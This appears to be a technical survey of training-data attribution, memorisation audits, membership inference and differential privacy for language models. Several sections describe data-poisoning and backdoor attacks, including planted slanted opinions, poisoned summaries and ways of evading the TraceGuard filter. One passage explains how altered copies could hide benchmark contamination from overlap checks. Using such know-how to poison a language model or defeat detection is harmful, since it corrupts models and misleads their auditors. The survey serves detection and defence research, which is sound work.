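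The random-subset test covers every example. Researchers train many models, each on a random subset of the data, such as half, and record how confident each model is in the output. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. If the scores are accurate, these totals rise and fall with the models' confidence. The correlation between the totals and the confidence is called the linear datamodelling score. According to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), calculating it takes hundreds of training runs, which is too many for large models. The test is also weak for poisoning. If an attacker has planted 50 near-copies of a page, a random half of the data will contain about 25 of them and almost never none, so the test cannot show what would happen if all 50 were removed.

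Planting examples takes only one training run, and the researchers know in advance which examples the method should find. But a simple text search might find them equally well, so the method's success means little without a comparison to that search.

### How simple text similarity compares

Jiao and colleagues made this comparison for several tasks. In one, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. Each method then ranked the training examples by how strongly they were connected to other unsafe examples kept out of training. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests.

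The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means that all the unsafe examples ranked above all the others, and a random ranking would score about 0.01. LESS is a version of TracIn for language models that uses the cosine similarity of gradients, averaged over checkpoints. WildGuard is a ready-made safety classifier that scores the examples without using the model trained on them.

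| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Comparing hidden states, which needs no gradients, worked almost perfectly until the researchers added the look-alikes. All the tracing methods then ranked many refusals as unsafe, apparently because refusals resemble unsafe examples in style and subject. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reported near-perfect results on harmful examples mixed with ordinary instructions, so its results might also get worse if look-alikes were added. WildGuard did almost as well with the look-alikes as without them, but it can only find examples that are obviously harmful. The rankings still had some practical value, because the models became safer when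 Jiao and colleagues retrained them without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest.

Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training texts, such as Microsoft with Google, to make the supporting texts harder to find by searching for shared words. For Pythia-1B, the gradient method LESS placed 50 per cent of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 38 per cent for hidden states and 31 per cent for BM25, the word-matching method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best gradient method and the comparison of hidden states both found about 63 per cent, and the plain inner product of gradients found fewer than BM25. The Llama results don't support the paper's conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods on this task.

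They also used the rankings to choose fine-tuning data meant to improve Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three random selections averaged 60.2 per cent. Data chosen by LESS scored 60.0, data chosen by the cosine similarity of gradients scored 58.4, and data chosen by a weighted comparison of hidden states scored 62.4. The gradient methods used about eleven times as much compute as random selection but scored no higher.

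### Fifty documents that state the same fact

The benchmarks on which BM25 beats gradient methods differ from the others in so many ways that we can't tell why it wins. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* therefore changes one property of the training data at a time. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could only have learned the answers from the planted documents. They then measured each method's recall. For a fact with 50 documents, recall is the share of those documents that appear in the method's top 50.

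TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. TRAK's recall also fell almost to zero when the researchers added distractors, which copied the format of the test question but described irrelevant functions. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. It would lose this advantage if an attacker used ordinary words.

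Much of this result came from how the methods score a document, rather than from 50 documents sharing the credit for one fact. When the researchers switched to log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the recall of the plain gradient product rose from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Redundant copies can therefore be found even when removing any one of them would not change the model's answer.

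The changes also helped in a retraining test on an existing set of facts. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining cut the model's accuracy by 30 per cent with the standard scores and by 46 per cent with the revised ones. For TRAK, log-odds alone increased the drop from 8 to 40 per cent. Counting only the top tokens made little difference in this test. The best number of tokens varied between tasks, and an investigator who does not already know the right answer has no obvious way to choose that number.

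### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Removing relevant examples does not always change the model. In studies cited by Luo and colleagues, including *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), deleting or reweighting influential examples often worked little better than doing the same to random ones. Luo's team wanted to know whether the problem was which examples researchers chose or what they then did with them.

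Their main experiments, on declining unanswerable questions, favoured the second explanation. They repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and training on the unmodified data gave 0.841. The influential examples are those that promote refusal according to their influence scores.

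| Change to the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that promote refusal should have made the model safer, but its safety score fell slightly. Deleting them should have done more harm than deleting random examples, but it did less. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Rewriting the examples' answers to comply instead of refuse had an effect that is hard to attribute to chance, and it was about twice as large for influential examples as for random ones.

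The scores therefore identified examples where new answers would matter, even though they failed to predict the effect of removing the old answers. This is more useful to an attacker than to an auditor. A developer could also use the scores to replace bad answers with good ones instead of deleting them. However, rewriting the influential examples to refuse cut the model's score on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful, from 0.516 to 0.252.

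In the experiments on unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues tried changing the weights by a range of other amounts. None helped, and they found no consistent relation between the weight and the model's behaviour.

### Why predictions and retraining disagree

The influence function estimates how far removing an example would move the minimum that training has reached. But a neural network's loss is non-convex, so it can have many separate minima, and when the model is retrained from the beginning, a small change to the data early on can send it towards a different one. The formula doesn't account for this because it only describes the loss near the finished model.

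The formula is also meant for very small changes in weight, but Luo's team doubled the weight of 2.5 per cent of the data or set it to zero. At that size, interactions between examples, such as redundancy, can matter a great deal, and the formula leaves them out.

A model's behaviour is harder to trace to training examples when the model goes through several stages of training. Each stage has its own data and loss, so a curvature estimate for fine-tuning does not describe pretraining. A search of the fine-tuning data can at best find the examples that brought out a behaviour, and will miss the pretraining documents that taught it. Effects also change within a stage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote influential examples that encouraged the model to decline, its behaviour often shifted sharply early in fine-tuning and then drifted back, so the examples' apparent importance depended on when the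 researchers measured it.

### Scores that change from run to run

Influence rankings can change by chance even when the training data stays the same. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (*f-INE*, 2025) trained a small handwritten-digit classifier twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. An image received a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. When they shuffled the data over several runs, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions each selected noticeably different sets of influential images from run to run.

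Averaging over runs reduces the problem, but it can hide differences that affect which example a developer should remove. Suppose removing one example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both have an average effect of 0.1 points, but a developer who will retrain once should remove the first, while one who will retrain many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

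Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily an observer could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. If the two groups' losses on a test output are normally distributed with the same spread, the influence is the distance between their means in standard deviations. An observer using the best cut-off would misclassify about 16 per cent of models at a distance of 2 and about 46 per cent at a distance of 0.2, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

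Measuring this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE approximates it from the checkpoints of one run. At each checkpoint, it compares the gradient of the test output with the gradients of a batch that includes the suspect example and a batch that doesn't. It then measures how far apart the two sets of results are. This takes little compute, but the model has trained on the suspect example in both cases. The method also measures only single-step effects, and Panda and colleagues rely on a mathematical bound to connect them to the effect of the whole run.

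Over three fine-tuning runs of Llama-3.1-8B, f-INE's scores were more stable than those of LESS, with 64 per cent lower variation relative to their average size. Stable scores are not necessarily accurate, and in a test on mislabelled digits f-INE beat TracIn by only 0.05 per cent.

### Finding planted opinions

Panda and colleagues also tested f-INE on poison that a reader might overlook. They added 50 instructions with slanted answers about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to LIMA, an instruction-tuning dataset. After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, Llama-3.1-8B gave 40 per cent more negative answers about Biden and 60 per cent more about abortion. They tested each topic with only ten two-choice questions, so a few answers account for the whole change.

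For Biden, f-INE placed more than 60 per cent of the planted examples in the top 20 per cent of its ranking, compared with 44 per cent for LESS. A random ranking would place 20 per cent there. Only f-INE ranked highly a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood. The story is mostly sympathetic, but mentions his "cynicism" and ends with doubts about his talk of unity. LESS uses only the average gradient similarity to the test questions, which was unremarkable for this story. f-INE uses the full range of values across checkpoints, which distinguished the story from other examples.

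These results are less impressive for a developer who wants to clean the data. Discarding the top fifth of the ranking would still leave up to 20 of the 50 planted examples, and the experiment does not show whether 20 would be enough to slant the model's answers.

### Must effective poison leave a strong trace?

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) argues that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if each has an unusually strong effect, so a defender can look for the poison among the most influential examples.

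They tested this on nine models that summarise documents. They replaced 10 per cent of the training summaries with ones that reversed the document's sentiment, used toxic language, changed a fact or portrayed a social group unfairly. Their method estimates how much each example influences the model's handling of 1,000 clean documents, keeps the most influential 20 per cent, and checks them for these four changes. It then applies gradient ascent to the flagged examples, stopping early if the model's ordinary summaries get worse.

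Between 71 and 86 per cent of the poisoned examples ranked in the top 20 per cent, which supports the argument for this kind of attack. Unlearning then removed the planted behaviour in about 85 per cent of cases. But for the smaller models, retraining without the flagged examples removed it completely and took only 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning alone.

The paper's detection figures are inconsistent. For BART-Large, 86 per cent of the sentiment-reversing examples ranked in the top 20 per cent, yet the method reportedly found 93 per cent of them after further checks. Checks that only discard candidates cannot find more examples than the ranking supplied. The influence figures may still be sound, but the final detection rates need an explanation.

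The experiment's setup also favours the argument. A summary that contradicts its document is hard to predict, so it has a large gradient, and poison made up a tenth of the data. When the researchers spread the poison evenly over high, medium and low influence scores, the reported detection rate fell from 90.4 to 73.8 per cent. Unlearning still worked about as well as before, so the undetected examples may have mattered less.

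Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, make a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. Using the same first-order approximation as other influence methods, they write the effect of an attack as a sum over the patterns that its examples share, such as a trigger or a repeated association:

total effect = sum of the effects of the shared patterns + remainder

If the attack needs a certain total effect to succeed, and the remainder is too small to produce it alone, at least one group of examples with a shared pattern must have a substantial combined effect, even if each example's own effect is small.

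Suppose 250 planted documents together raise the log-probability of the attacker's chosen output by 5, or 0.02 each on average. If chance moves every document's score up or down by about 0.1, a planted document looks much like a clean one, so ranking documents one at a time would not reveal the planted ones. Their combined score of 5 stands out clearly from the chance variation in their total, which is only about 0.1 × √250 = 1.6. But calculating that total requires already knowing which 250 documents to add up.

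TraceGuard tries to find such groups in collections of images and captions before anyone trains a model on them. It looks for repeated phrases, and for examples whose images resemble one set while their captions resemble another. Li and colleagues accept that their theory does not prove poison will show these signs, so they tested the method on 19 attacks. On average, it removed 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. In models trained on the filtered data, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time.

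Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the method removed 91 per cent of the poison, but the attack worked as well as before. In a separate check, removing only the detected examples left a success rate of 79 per cent, while removing all the poison reduced it to less than 2 per cent. The few remaining examples were enough for the attack to work, as one would expect if many of the planted examples were redundant. A high detection rate is therefore poor evidence that a defence has worked unless the researchers also retrain and test the model.

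Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked could sometimes avoid it. In one case, varying both the images and the wording reduced detection to 1 per cent, but it also cut the attack's success rate with no defence in place from 87 to 8 per cent. This fits the claim that an attacker cannot remove the shared pattern without weakening the attack. In another case, using two alternative wordings reduced detection to 13 per cent and raised the attack's success rate against the defence from 1.6 to 16.5 per cent, so hiding the pattern doesn't always weaken the attack enough to protect the developer.

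The amount of poison also matters. In tests of the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four poisoning rates below 5 per cent. The 250 documents that made language models write gibberish were far less than 5 per cent of the training data. TraceGuard also removed 5 to 10 per cent of the examples in clean, single-source collections and 20 per cent in a clean one with mixed sources, so a developer cannot take a removal as a sign of an attack.

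### What a defender needs

All of these methods require the training data, which outside auditors seldom have. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | Model access | Knowledge of the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LESS and f-INE | Checkpoints from training (100 in f-INE's main tests) | Examples of the unwanted output |
| Thota and Nilizadeh's filter | The fine-tuned model's parameters | The kinds of manipulation to check for, and some clean data |
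| TraceGuard | None | None |

Thota and Nilizadeh also describe a test for defenders who have a model but not its training data. The test makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measures how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summaries. The increase was larger for poisoned models than for clean ones. A defender can use this result as a reason to avoid a model, but not to identify the training examples responsible.

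The hardest requirement to meet is a known bad output. The methods in Jiao and colleagues' safety test started with unsafe examples from the same datasets as the hidden ones, and f-INE started with questions about the two topics the researchers had poisoned. A real defender may not know which topic to ask about. If the planted behaviour appears only after a trigger, tracing cannot start until someone finds the trigger or sees the behaviour in use.

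## How does an audit measure what one example contributed to memorisation?

A memorisation audit starts from a training text instead of a bad output, so the auditor knows to measure the model's confidence in that text. High confidence alone is hard to interpret, because it may come from training on the text or from the text being easy to predict.

### Three definitions of memorisation

Researchers call a text "memorised" in at least three senses:

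- **Extraction:** the model reproduces the text after a prompt. In a common version of the test, the prompt is the first part of the text and the model has to continue it word for word.
- **High confidence:** the model gives the text a probability above some threshold.
- **Counterfactual memorisation:** the model is more confident in the text than it would have been without training on it.

An auditor can check the first two with only the model and the text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the third also requires the training data and models retrained without the text.

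Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the third definition from earlier work on classifiers. For a text *x*:

memorisation of *x* = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

The influence of *x* on another text, *y*, has the same form:

influence of *x* on *y* = average performance on *y* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *y* of models trained without *x*

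Memorisation is therefore the influence of a text on itself. The averages are taken over random selections of the other training data and over the randomness in training. "Performance" can be log-probability or another measure of how well the model predicts the text.

Suppose the private letter ends with a stock polite closing of 20 tokens. Models trained with the letter give each token a probability of 0.90, and models trained without it give each 0.85. The probability of the whole closing is 0.90<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent, with the letter and 0.85<sup>20</sup>, or about 4 per cent, without it.

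| Definition | With the letter | Without the letter | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, always taking the most likely token | Reproduced | Not checked (also reproduced) | Memorised |
| High confidence, with a threshold of 10% | 12% | Not checked (4%) | Memorised |
| Counterfactual | 12% | 4% | Training on the letter tripled the probability |

The extraction test gives the same result for a model that never saw the letter. Lesci and colleagues explain that using extraction to measure the effect of training assumes that the model could not have produced the text without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a stock phrase.

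The extraction test can also miss a large effect. If training raises the probability of each token in a 20-token password from 0.01 to 0.30, the model has learned a lot about the password. But the probability of the whole password is still about one in 29 billion, so sampling will almost never produce it.

### Training models with and without the text

To compare models trained with a document to models trained without it, Zhang's team trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters for each of three datasets. Each model trained for 60 epochs on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from the other 300. The team could therefore use the same 400 models to make the comparison for every document. Rankings of the documents by memorisation were already fairly stable with 96 models.

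Performance here is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct. One news report, about a Texas student suspended from school, had a memorisation score of 0.28, meaning that training on the report raised accuracy on it by 28 percentage points. Near-identical pages about share options scored only about 0.04, since a model could learn the template from other copies. The highest scores, above 0.5, went mostly to unusual text, such as passages in capitals, lists and mixtures of languages. Some very difficult texts scored low because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

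The strongest influences were between near-copies. Training on one Reuters article raised accuracy on an identical article outside the training data by 38 points, the same amount as on the article itself. Training on a report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on that report by 21 points, but on a differently worded report of the same recall by only 3.6 points. Most texts outside the training data showed almost no influence from any single document.

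This does not rule out the subtler effects on unrelated text described earlier. Accuracy changes only when the model's first choice changes. In the polite formula example, accuracy would therefore be 100 per cent with or without the letter, and the memorisation score would be zero. Zhang and colleagues also saw no clear relationship between texts when the influence was below 0.02.

A design that needs less compute uses two models, each trained on half of the data. *TRAP* (2026) shows that the difference between them is an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorisation, meaning it is right on average over many random splits. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because the random split and randomness in training also make the models differ.

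### Using the order of the training data

Averages over many models describe a training procedure, but an auditor usually wants to know about one particular model. In 2024, Lesci and colleagues showed how to estimate memorisation from the saved checkpoints of a single run, with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It compares the improvement on a batch of training texts with the improvement on texts the model never trained on:

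memorisation of a batch = (its log-probability now − its log-probability just before training on it) − (the same change for untrained texts)

For example, suppose a batch's average log-probability per token rises from −2.50 just before the model trains on it to −2.30 at the end of the run. Over the same period, the average for texts the model never trains on rises from −2.60 to −2.45. The estimate is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. Comparing only the final values would give 0.15, because the batch was easier to predict from the start.

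The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved equally on both groups. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Neither assumption requires the two groups to be equally difficult.

Lesci's team applied the method to Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Many texts had no detectable effect by the end of the first pass through the data, and the texts seen at the end of the pass had the strongest effects. Results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the largest one, so a developer could study memorisation on a small model first.

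The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers had to treat all the texts between two checkpoints as one group. The estimates are averages for these groups, so they cannot show whether the model memorised a particular letter.

### Inserting texts at random

An auditor who can influence the training data can set up a fair comparison before training. The auditor prepares a set of similar texts and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it. After training, the model's average confidence in the excluded texts estimates what its average confidence in the included texts would have been if it had not trained on them.

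These texts are often canaries, which are written for the audit and appear in no other document. A canary might be a made-up sentence with a random number in it. The model is unlikely to learn the canary from anything else, which almost removes the problem of the polite formula.

The choice of canary depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) explains that very unusual canaries can reveal the worst-case risk, while canaries resembling the real data are more informative about the risk to ordinary users. It generates canaries by sampling from a language model at high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Auditors can repeat a canary to test how well the model protects a secret that several people share.

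Banaei and colleagues used this design, with mostly real documents, in their OLMo 2 experiment. In 85.4 per cent of pairs, a single exposure raised the model's confidence in the inserted document more than in its matched partner. But the size of the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times the average. The average effect can therefore be reliable even when the effect for any one document is very uncertain.

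### Membership inference

In membership inference, the auditor does not know whether the text was in the training data and tries to find out from the model's confidence in it. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, compares two explanations for that confidence. The auditor trains some reference models with the text and others without it, fits a normal distribution to the confidence values in each group, and calculates:

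likelihood ratio = density of the observed confidence among models trained with the text ÷ its density among models trained without it

For the polite formula, the average log-probability per token is −0.105 in models trained with the letter and −0.163 in models trained without it. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 in both groups and the model under audit has a value of −0.10. This value is about 2.2 times as likely if the model trained on the letter as if it did not. If the auditor initially thought there was an even chance that the model trained on the letter, the probability is now about 69 per cent. If only one in 500 candidate texts was in the training data, the probability is still less than half a per cent.

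Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Attacks without reference models have done badly on large training sets. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that these attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

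In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test whether stronger attacks would work. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack; using 256 improved the attack little. When the models trained once on an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 and did not steadily rise or fall with model size.

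Repeated training on the same data made the attack stronger. Halving a 44-million-parameter model's dataset and training on it twice raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. In a separate experiment, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten.

The same study compared membership inference with extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. The researchers then measured how easily the model could continue each text from its first 50 tokens. Even the easiest training text to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A text can therefore leave a detectable trace in a model that will almost never reproduce it, as in the password example.

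In a 2026 update, Banaei and colleagues compared the model's confidence in each document with that of a single reference model, and tested how much the choice of reference mattered. The last column of the table addresses an easier question, whether the model trained on a whole collection. It shows how many matched pairs of documents the auditor needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such training, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

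| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint from before the final training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Developers' own run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. A real auditor would not have the reference model in the last row, but a retrained one worked almost as well. The retrained model used exactly the developers' data, which few outsiders could reproduce.

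Even the best reference gave weak evidence about single documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of excluded documents, the attack found only 3.8 per cent of inserted ones. Adjusting each score for the random variation between its tokens raised this to 8.8 per cent. For arXiv papers, the share found rose from 6 per cent after one exposure to 41 after four and 79 after eight. Each figure for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs.

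The usefulness of a positive result also depends on what share of the candidate documents were in the training data. If half were, 79 per cent of the documents flagged by the basic attack would really have been in the training data. If only 0.2 per cent were, more than 99 per cent of the flagged documents would be false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LiRA, and recommends using it to rank texts by risk instead of identifying a few as certain members of the training data.

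### Limiting what one example can change

The methods so far measure the effects of particular texts. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits the effect of any example a dataset might contain. Consider two datasets that differ only in whether they include one example. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of outcomes:

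probability of the outcome with the example ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × probability without it + δ

The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped. The outcome can be any property of the trained model or any text it generates. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are 0, the example cannot have any effect.

In the polite formula example, including the letter in training raises the model's probability of writing the formula from 4 to 12 per cent, a factor of about 3.1. If δ is zero, the training procedure's ε must be at least the natural logarithm of this factor, about 1.14.

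Developers usually achieve differential privacy with a version of gradient descent called DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates a separate gradient for every example in the batch and scales down any that are longer than a set limit. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise and uses the result to update the parameters. The limit restricts how much any one example can change the model, however surprising its content, and the noise makes the remaining effect hard to distinguish from chance.

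*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from start to finish. Its developers acknowledge that it is still less useful than comparable models trained without this protection. A common alternative is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

The guarantee is weaker for groups. If we remove *k* examples one at a time, each removal can change the probability by another factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, so the limit becomes:

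probability with the group ≤ e<sup>kε</sup> × probability without it + δ × (1 + e<sup>ε</sup> + … + e<sup>(k−1)ε</sup>)

If the letter appears on three pages and the guarantee covers one page at a time, the limit on the letter's total effect is a factor of e<sup>3ε</sup>. For ε = 1, this is about 20 instead of 2.7. Developers can protect a larger unit, such as all the data from one user, but this would not cover copies posted by other people.

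### Auditing the guarantee with canaries

The proof behind a differentially private procedure gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit by measuring how much leakage someone can detect. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the proof or the software probably contains a mistake.

The traditional audit trains many models with and without one canary, and tests how well an attack can tell the two groups apart. If the attack correctly flags a share TPR of the models trained with the canary and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, then:

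ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

For example, if δ is negligible and an attack flags 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. The auditor can only estimate these shares, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. This makes it unlikely that the audit will overstate the leakage by chance.

Hundreds of training runs are too expensive for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced them with many canaries in a single run:

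1. Flip a separate coin for each canary to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score the canaries, for example by the model's confidence in them.
4. Guess that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were excluded, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is zero, the guarantee limits the chance of each correct guess to e<sup>ε</sup> ÷ (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>), or about 73 per cent for ε = 1. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. If ε were 1.6, the limit would be about 83 per cent, and the chance of getting at least 90 right would be less than 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that ε is at least 1.6.

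The audit changes many examples at once, but it does not have to rely on the weaker privacy guarantee for groups of examples. Steinke and colleagues proved that, because the coin flips are independent, one run with many canaries provides almost as much evidence as many runs with one canary each, as long as δ is small. They tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, which guaranteed an ε of at most 4. The audit showed that ε was at least 1.8, using access to the model's parameters throughout training, which outside auditors seldom have.

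An audit can give a low result because the canaries were hard to detect or the attack was weak, even if the model leaks a lot. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run audits can also underestimate the true ε, although their lower limits are valid. To narrow this gap, *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses influence functions to choose better canaries, and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets more information from the scores by proving that they are approximately normally distributed.

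### What the guarantee means for poisoning

Differential privacy also limits what an attacker can achieve with a few poisoned examples, because the guarantee holds for any example, including a malicious one. Suppose training on clean data has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model with some unwanted behaviour. The table shows the highest chance the guarantee allows after an attacker adds poisoned examples, assuming δ is zero.

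| Poisoned examples | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| 250 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 12% |

These limits describe the worst case, so an attack with 10 examples might fail at ε = 1 even though the guarantee could not rule it out. Protection against the 250 documents that made models write gibberish would require an ε far below 1. The guarantee cannot rule out that 250 examples raise the chance of a backdoor from 1 to 99 per cent once ε reaches ln 99 ÷ 250, or about 0.018, compared with 4.6 for a single example.

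A canary audit cannot provide this protection either, because it gives a lower limit on ε and ruling out an attack requires an upper limit.

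## What can mislead a memorisation audit?

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) explains that the simplest membership tests rely on models' tendency to be more confident in texts they trained on. But training on one text also changes a model's confidence in others. A model can therefore be confident in a text it never trained on, or have memorised a text that the auditor's prompts don't elicit.

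### Completing text that was not in the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text and retraining. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

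The retrained models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences. When the researchers searched the original data for a few of these, chosen at random, they found near-copies of every one. Many of the sequences were templates, such as a genealogy site's introduction to a surname, where little but the name changes from page to page.

A stricter filter deleted any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. This cut the completion rate to about 1 per cent but removed 31 per cent of the training data. Many of the sequences the model could still complete followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

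The 40 per cent figure applies only to sequences that the original model could complete, which are not typical text. When Bordt and Pawelczyk ran a similar search on OLMo 2 1B, many of the completed passages were software licences and other boilerplate. If a model completed a long, unusual passage from a private letter, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had trained on it, because all the completions Liu and colleagues found were explained by near-copies or recognisable patterns.

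The same results complicate requests to delete data. Researchers judge unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the text, but here the retrained model often still reproduced it. A model's ability to complete a text therefore doesn't prove that the developer ignored a request to delete it.

Someone can also produce this effect deliberately. The researchers took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made 2,000 altered versions of each, and fine-tuned models on them. Replacing about half the tokens with random ones was enough to hide the text from a search for shared phrases, but even a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce the original word for word. The one-step formula suggests that this happens because the surviving tokens push the model in a consistent direction across the versions, while the effects of the random ones largely cancel out. A dishonest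 developer could use this method to train on a benchmark's questions and still pass a check for overlapping text.

### Near-copies that add up

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorisation. They wrote 100-token canaries and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to add it and a set of altered copies to a training dataset. They continued training four small models on this data, ran membership inference on the canaries, and worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC.

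| Change to each copy | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered through the data | 0.48 |

The first two rows give the range across models, and the other rows are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Each set of copies included the original canary, so this experiment shows that near-copies strengthen a model's memory of a text it has seen. The deletion experiment gives better evidence about texts the model has not seen.

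Near-copies are common even in training data from which developers have removed duplicate documents. In one such dataset, SlimPajama, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. If each near-copy had 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, the 3,000 would have the same effect as 1,800 exact copies, so deleting all the exact copies would leave most of the total effect in place. This is a rough estimate, because the effect of each near-copy may change when there are thousands of them.

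*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, shows that such copies easily escape the usual filters. Many developers delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but changing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token sequence was enough to avoid such a filter. With four tokens changed at random positions, ten copies gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for one.

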